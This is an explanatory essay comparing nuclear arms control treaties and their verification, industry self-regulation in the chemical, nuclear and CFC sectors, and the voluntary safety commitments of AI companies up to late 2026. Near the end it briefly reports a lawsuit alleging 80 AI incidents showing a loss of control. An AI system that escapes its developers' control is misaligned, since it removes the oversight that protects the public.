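The Geneva talks had stalled mainly over inspections. Seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check suspicious tremors. By early 1963, it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three at most.

In July, negotiators in Moscow avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect these explosions without inspectors because the debris drifts across borders. This was how the United States detected the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, which the Soviet government had not announced. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*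 (1996), notes that the test might have stayed secret without a long-range detection system, which was ready only just in time.

All three signatories moved their tests underground, but they didn't test any less. The table totals the Arms Control Association's yearly figures for the periods around each step.

| Period | What was in place | Tests by the US, Soviet Union/Russia and Britain | Tests by other countries |
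|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Nothing | 171 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | Unwritten moratorium | 0 | 3 |
| 1961–62 | Nothing, after the moratorium collapsed | 246 | 3 |
| 1953–62 | The ten years before the partial ban | 508 | 6 |
| 1964–73 | The ten years after the partial ban | 566 | 60 |
| 1983–92 | The last ten years before all three stopped | 246 | 80 |
| 1993–96 | National moratoria during talks on a full ban | 0 | 13 |
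| 1997–2025 | National moratoria, and a full ban not in force | 0 | 10 |

The treaty's three original parties tested about 11% more often in the decade after it than in the decade before. Three quarters of all nuclear tests during the Cold War took place underground, according to the United Nations, and the great majority were for developing weapons or studying their effects. The treaty was very good for public health, but it probably did not slow the technology much. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit still allowed plenty of work on warhead design.

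It also bound only the countries that joined. France and China refused, and China carried out all 23 of its atmospheric tests after 1963.

### The ban that never took effect

The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. The American moratorium began as a 1992 law in which Congress imposed a nine-month halt and barred tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the legal bar, and presidents have since continued the moratorium by choice.

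The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. To take effect, it needs ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth country, Russia, ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

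Even so, testing has almost stopped. The Arms Control Association counts 168 tests in the ten years up to 1996 and only ten in the three decades since. India and Pakistan carried out four of those ten and North Korea the other six, and none of the three had signed the test ban treaty.

The treaty has helped governments check on each other's restraint, even though it isn't in force and the moratoria are voluntary national decisions. Its signatories have spent nearly thirty years building a monitoring system of 337 stations and laboratories that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The system is more than 90% complete, and all the signatories can see the results. In 1959, a government that kept its promise not to test had only its own instruments and spies to tell it whether the others had done the same. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, explains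 in Chernenko's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) that Russia still runs the 32 sites on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, although it has revoked its ratification.

The system's main gap is on-site inspection, the same issue that held up the talks in 1963. The treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised one in Namibia, at a fictional test site.

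That gap has begun to matter. In October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries. Digi24's *Rusia amenință SUA că reluarea testelor nucleare poate declanșa* reports that in February 2026 a US official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of setting off a ten-ton underground explosion on 22 June 2020, citing data from neighbouring Kazakhstan. Other American officials claimed that China was preparing tests of several hundred tons and that Russia had secretly carried out small ones. Both countries deny this.

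The alleged Chinese explosion, at ten tons, would have had about one two-thousandth of the yield of the first Soviet bomb. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about a kiloton, a hundred times larger. If the treaty were in force, its members could vote to send inspectors to the site. Because it is not, no neutral body has the right to inspect the site when Washington makes an accusation and Beijing denies it.

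The testing moratoria were still in place in November 2026, but their future looked uncertain. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), promised "proportionate" countermeasures if any country tested, and thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. Each government was holding off as long as the others did, which is better than racing but could change in a day.

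The United States has selfish reasons not to resume full nuclear tests. It has data from 1,030 tests, compared with China's 45, and it can simulate explosions on supercomputers. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expect that if it did resume, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. A freeze on testing therefore suits the country that learned the most before it began, and is much less attractive to countries that are behind.

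### How governments learned to check

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the first serious plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

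Each side's plan required the other to take the bigger risk first. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Stalin suspected that the aim was a permanent American monopoly, and Holloway concludes that he would have rejected the plan even if it had included a veto, according to The New York Review of Books. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of the year, and the plan failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

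Later treaties required far less. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them, provided they negotiated in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards.

Safeguards work like a bank audit. A country declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, weigh and measure samples, and install seals and cameras. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is eight kilograms for plutonium, before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

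Inspections of declared nuclear material do not cover undeclared sites. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at such sites. In 1997, the IAEA therefore introduced an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and more information in countries that accept it. Safeguards have never limited how many weapons the five recognised nuclear powers can build.

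The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. In 1972, the two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither would let the other's inspectors in, so they used satellites to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

SALT could limit only what satellites could count. They could count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so the treaty did not limit warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their warhead totals grew rapidly through the 1970s while the number of launchers barely changed. Anyone who wants to limit AI will face a similar choice between limiting what matters and limiting what outsiders can count.

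Inspectors finally got in under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or not, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single banned missile is proof of a violation. Under the treaty:

- Each country listed its missiles and where it kept them, and the other's inspectors checked the list.
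- Inspectors watched as crews blew up, burned or crushed the missiles, 2,692 in all.
- For 13 years, each side could visit former missile sites at short notice.
- Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah.

The Votkinsk factory had made one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and continued to make a permitted one whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Satellite images could not have shown which of the two was inside a closed railway car, but American inspectors could measure vehicles as they left the factory and X-ray some of the containers.

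New START, which took effect in February 2011, applied these methods to long-range weapons. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* lists the treaty's limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and the two sides notified each other when they moved one. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile, and their hosts removed its nose cone so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to avoid revealing how they worked.

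This solved the problem that SALT had avoided, though only for deployed long-range weapons. New START didn't limit stored warheads or tactical (battlefield) weapons. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

### Withdrawing, cheating and running out

Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if its "supreme interests" are in danger, provided it gives notice. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months, and the INF Treaty required six. In 1961, the Soviet Union gave two days' notice before breaking the voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. A notice period won't stop a determined government, but it gives others time to object, bargain or prepare.

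North Korea hid plutonium work while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build such defences. It left the INF Treaty in August 2019 because it had concluded that Russia was developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 as planned, so inspectors could not settle the dispute by visiting a factory.

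New START weakened in stages. The two sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges, blaming Western support for Ukraine. But both Russia and the Biden administration promised to keep to the treaty's limits, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

From 2023, the limits rested on something close to voluntary restraint. According to ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, the United States never accused Russia of failing to adhere to them. However, in January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it couldn't confirm Russia's compliance, and that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Satellites still showed where the missiles were, but no one was inspecting them to count the warheads inside.

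New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used their one permitted extension, so Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump said in an interview, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). On the day it expired, he called for a better treaty instead. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

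If there was such a deal, it had no lasting result. In October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) reported that there were no treaties limiting the two arsenals, no unspoken understandings and no talks. Washington wants any new treaty to include China. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia argues that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

Binding limits on strategic arsenals have lapsed more than once since 1972. The freeze on launchers agreed that year expired in 1977. Its successor, SALT II, never took effect because the US Senate didn't ratify it, yet both governments broadly followed it until the United States deliberately exceeded one of its limits in 1986. Another gap, of 14 months, came just before New START. The president of the UN General Assembly was therefore not quite right to say in November that strategic arsenals had no binding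 limits for the first time since 1972 (reported in UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN*, 2026).

These gaps are some of the best evidence for voluntary restraint between rivals. But each time, governments were following limits that negotiators had already worked out. In the gaps of 1977 and 2009, they were also negotiating a replacement, which they were not doing in late 2026.

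### Would they have stopped anyway?

In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today, nine do. Treaties explain at most part of the difference, because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never tried to build a bomb, and many that could have built one had American protection or didn't think it was worth building.

Treaties also have a selection problem, because governments choose which ones to sign. If they sign only treaties that require what they already planned to do, compliance will be high even though the treaties changed nothing.

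Several nuclear treaties restricted activities that the signatories had already stopped or no longer needed. The United States had stopped adding missile silos in 1967, five years before SALT froze their number. The nuclear powers banned atmospheric tests only once they knew how to test underground. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that China and France both announced during the talks on the comprehensive ban that they needed more tests first. France set off six bombs in 1995 and 1996, China kept testing until July 1996, and both signed that September.

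The United States also reduced its warhead stockpile before any treaty required it to. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen by more than a quarter by 1989. More accurate missiles had replaced many older weapons, and once each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, thousands of extra warheads added little. But the same logic of deterrence applied to the Soviet Union, whose stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, so deterrence alone can't explain the American cuts.

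Some of the fastest cuts happened without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later. By contrast, START, the long-range arms treaty they had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. But nobody ever inspected the tactical weapons, and the two countries later argued over whether Russia had kept its word. In 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno called Russia's larger stock of them an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The dispute was still an obstacle to the next treaty 35 years after the informal cuts.

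The INF Treaty is the strongest evidence that treaties can do more than confirm existing plans. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, including hundreds of fairly new SS-20s. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, but the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. He could not have achieved that by scrapping Soviet missiles unilaterally.

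I think the selection argument fails as proof that treaties do nothing. A government may be willing to stop only if its rival stops too, as in an assurance game. The treaty it signs will then match its wishes and still change what it does. Gorbachev's decisions in 1987 fit this well. In February he abandoned a test moratorium that the United States had refused to join, and in December he agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles under a treaty that bound both sides and let each check the other. This comparison is only suggestive because missiles and tests differ, but the leaders and the rivalry were the same.

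New START's expiry may provide a better test. The United States and Russia both have missiles that could carry more warheads than they did under the treaty, and adding some would take months, much less time than building new submarines or silos. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States and so has a stake in defending it, told ABC News that its legal limits had restrained any Russian attempt to build up. If both arsenals are still close to 1,550 deployed warheads in a few years, the treaty was probably not restraining them much. If they grow, that would not by itself show that the treaty had been restraining them, because China's build-up would have given Washington a reason to want more warheads with or without a treaty.

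## When has industry self-regulation changed what companies do?

Under self-regulation, an industry or profession writes rules and applies them to its own members. Companies, unlike governments, have an authority above them that can punish them, and this can make a difference even when the rules are their own. Chemical companies and nuclear power companies each tried self-regulation after a notorious accident, with very different results. Some makers of chlorofluorocarbons went further and asked governments to limit their product worldwide.

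### Why one company's accident hurts its rivals

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Most outsiders couldn't tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so they lost trust in the whole industry. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public.

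Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how much one company's accident hurt the share prices of others. They studied 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal itself, and tracked the shares of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share price of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%. By comparison, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period.

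Companies in this position have a good reason to police one another, but they can also try to restore the industry's reputation without changing much else. After American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989, an accident at one company did negligible damage to its rivals' share prices. Barnett and King suggest that plant tours and prompt information after accidents had reassured people. Their result shows that the code protected the industry's share prices, but it doesn't measure whether the code protected the people who lived near the plants.

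### A code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a code with over 100 management practices but no emissions targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and using less office paper might have counted. Each company graded its own progress once a year. Competition law limits the penalties a trade association can impose, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for neglecting the code. One of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion with no threat of punishment behind it.

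King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 American chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox scored each company in three steps:

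1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each one is. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally release that year, and subtracted this from the actual figure.
3. They averaged the results across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

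Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That check is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that the code brought no visible improvement but may not have made members any worse.

The industry's toxic emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that the code had not caused. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures of this kind. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to Responsible Care.

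King and Lenox argue that a code without sanctions attracts poor performers, who join for the good publicity, and lets members neglect its requirements. Neglect seems to explain the slow progress better than an influx of poor performers does. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, but the association had existed since 1872, so many of them had probably joined long before it had a code. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join afterward.

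The code may have done more to prevent accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching members' plants with similar ones lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents.

The larger figure assumes that pressure from pollution regulators pushed companies to join but didn't otherwise affect accidents. That is doubtful, because a company in trouble with regulators might improve how it runs its plants in general. But even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year. It makes sense that joining would reduce accidents but not emissions. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours, so a company will often take free advice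 on avoiding explosions even if nobody enforces it.

From 2005, the association required outside certification, as critics had wanted, but this seems to have made little difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no effect on emissions at 821 plants.

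One possible reason is that the law had come to require most of what Responsible Care covered. Quality Digest reports that by 2002 only 25% of the program went beyond legal requirements, compared with 87% in 1988. Another is that certifiers mainly check a company's management system, and a company with an excellent procedure for setting targets can still set easy ones. Audits of AI companies could fail in the same way if the auditors only confirm that a safety process exists.

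### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied how other dangerous industries had become safer. Nuclear companies were also linked financially, because US law requires all reactor owners to help pay compensation if damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's insurance. One industry leader, quoted by Barnett and King, described each licensee as "a hostage of each other licensee."

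That leader was the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities set up later in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to examine every American nuclear plant. It keeps the results from the public but presents them to the industry's chief executives at a meeting they must attend. Executives with weak plants face criticism there from their peers.

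This seems to have held their attention. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, who ran a power company with one nuclear station and dozens of other plants. He said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but was less clear about two of his coal-fired units.

Besides embarrassment, companies can face penalties from insurers and the federal regulator. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox mention two occasions when INPO shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, one of which ended in a shutdown.

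Peer pressure alone did not always work. For years, INPO urged the owner of the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania to improve how it ran the plant. The owner did too little, and INPO had no power to stop the reactors. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the station to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its top executives soon left.

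INPO's overall effect is hard to measure because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. There has been at least one near miss since then. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the corrosion before it got that far.

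INPO also had an easier job than Responsible Care. Most utilities had local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost nothing by sharing good ideas. Safety often paid for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

New companies may not share this view. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another told Camacho that it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the regulator was planning fewer inspections, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. Reducing inspections looks unwise, since the regulator's power helped to create that culture and some newcomers may never join INPO.

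### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that year that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health.

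This commitment was voluntary and conditional, and DuPont kept the right to decide when the evidence was good enough. The US government acted first, banning CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. DuPont had begun to look for substitutes but largely gave up in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The alternatives would have cost much more, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs were legal.

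In September 1986, DuPont announced that it supported international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their production and use of the main CFCs, then halve both by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so that a company could not escape the limits by moving production there and selling to its old customers.

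People still argue about why DuPont changed its mind. Scientific evidence, the most flattering explanation, accounts for the company's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs much better than for its 1986 change of position. British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause when DuPont announced its new position the following year. The company also continued to reject a complete halt. In early March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

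DuPont said in 1986 that substitutes were still about five years away, even with the right incentives, though some people suspect that it had one ready and wanted governments to ban the old product. It did have promising chemicals and a large research department, which gave it an advantage over smaller producers. But it needed regulation to create a market for substitutes, so the limits and the substitutes each helped to bring about the other.

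DuPont's wish for a common rule fits the timing best. By 1986, a lawsuit had forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to set a date for deciding on further controls. American producers had already lost most of their CFC sales for spray cans, while European producers had kept theirs. DuPont had reason to expect new American limits, and it preferred limits that also bound its foreign competitors. It could also afford them, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

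DuPont acted out of self-interest, as the Chicago meatpackers had when they backed federal inspection, but the treaty worked. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. DuPont's 1974 promise, by contrast, had not stopped production in the twelve years before the company asked for international limits.

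### How the threat of law supports a private code

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain how a regulator can rely on cooperation without being naive. The regulator first tries to persuade a company to comply. If the company refuses, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and finally to taking away its licence. Persuasion should settle most cases, because the company knows what will follow if it refuses. The middle steps are important. If a regulator can only close a company or do nothing, the company may guess that it will do nothing about a minor breach.

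Ayres and Braithwaite also propose "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes safety rules for its own operations, and the regulator approves them and can punish the company for breaking them. This uses the company's knowledge without letting it judge its own rules or compliance.

Offshore oil suggests the difference that public enforcement can make. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require operators to show the regulator how they would manage their main dangers. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body and the industry's chief lobbyist, resisted a similar requirement for years and favoured voluntary practices. It also wrote many of the safety standards that the government adopted. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that these standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

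From 2004 to 2009, worker deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Other differences between the regions may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to blame the gap on a few bad employers when so many of the companies were the same.

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a Tuck School of Business piece in which Andrew King discusses his research, concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. According to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), regulators in Japan and Europe threaten stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary programmes.

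But the effect of a threatened law depends on whom it would hurt. Suppose a code costs each company 5, and the law would cost each company 40. If every company follows the code, the chance of the law falls from 60% to 20%, with each company contributing equally to the reduction. This saves each company 16 on average.

- With two companies, each one's compliance saves it 8, which is more than the 5 it costs, so both comply.
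- With twenty companies, each one's compliance saves it only 0.8, so each would rather leave the effort to the others.

A stronger threat of the same kind wouldn't solve the second problem. Even if a law were certain to pass without full compliance and certain not to pass with it, each of the twenty companies would save only 2 by complying. But a penalty of more than 4.2 for any company that broke the code would solve it, even with the original threat.

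The numbers are invented, but they help explain the difference between the two industries. Chemical companies feared new laws that would apply to all of them, and one company could neglect Responsible Care with little effect. A nuclear operator that ignored INPO risked higher insurance costs and the closure of its own plant.

### From safer products to slower invention

Self-regulation has the best chance where a few companies share a reputation, outsiders can inspect them, and a company that cheats loses something it values. The shared reputation seems to be what leads companies to start regulating themselves. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. But the chemical industry also had that motive, so it isn't enough to make self-regulation work. Outside inspection also did little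 to improve Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, when it was finally introduced.

Frontier AI has few leading companies, and people who distrust one may well distrust the others. But the companies' voluntary commitments mostly lack anything like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant. A public authority could add that power without writing every safety rule itself, if it had enough expertise to notice when a company's own rules were too weak.

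Slowing AI development would be harder than what these industries did, because none of them had to invent more slowly. A chemical company with fewer accidents could sell as much as before, and a reactor with fewer emergency shutdowns could sell more electricity. The Montreal Protocol even sped up research, because whoever found a good replacement for CFCs could sell it to DuPont's old customers. An AI company that agrees to delay a better model may have nothing to sell in its place. These cases give reason to hope that AI companies would report incidents or improve security, since such measures can pay for themselves or prevent a scandal that would hurt every company. They give much less reason to expect that companies would hold back a profitable new model without a rule that also held back their rivals.

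## How far have AI companies restrained themselves?

AI companies slowed down somewhat in 2026, although no federal law required it. They interrupted training, shelved a model and let outside evaluators into their offices. Their written promises gave little reason to expect this, because the companies had been loosening them since 2025.

### Promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run it. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

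Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into specific criteria and scored each of the 16 companies on public evidence that it had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

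These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well but not describe its defences, because the description would help thieves. But a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise can't be reassured by precautions it doesn't know about.

The commitments that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came much closer to pacing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were among them. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. As written, this is a conditional moratorium, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it.

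In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on some non-public material, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be right even if the argument for it was inadequate.

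By November, there was a sharper disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that the company seemed to have already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would publish its own view of where it stood within weeks. Because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

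### How the promises loosened

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3, including tests to detect when a model was approaching level 4. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without those detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did specify which abilities would require level 4.

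The timing of a company's rule matters because a company that has already built its model can choose a rule that the model passes. Before it builds the model, it doesn't yet know what it will have to give up to follow the rule.

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

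In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its self-imposed requirements if a less careful rival released a high-risk system. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A conditional promise can still restrain companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slow pace because each would speed up if the other did. Similarly, rivals might see less point in lowering their standards if they believed OpenAI would match any drop. But the threat only works on a company that is worried about OpenAI's safeguards. A company that wants to release a risky model quickly may welcome lower standards, and OpenAI's clause then lets the least careful developer influence OpenAI's safeguards.

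### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, notes that the accord calls for independent checks without explaining how to carry them out.

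Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, but it does seem to have encouraged one company, OpenAI, to admit outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its first assessors in November, it said they would help it meet its commitments under the accord. Political pressure is a likelier explanation than the accord alone, since OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators and California sued it the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

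### Have the evaluators got in?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Both companies now have some evaluators in place, but on very different terms.

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both companies were privately negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

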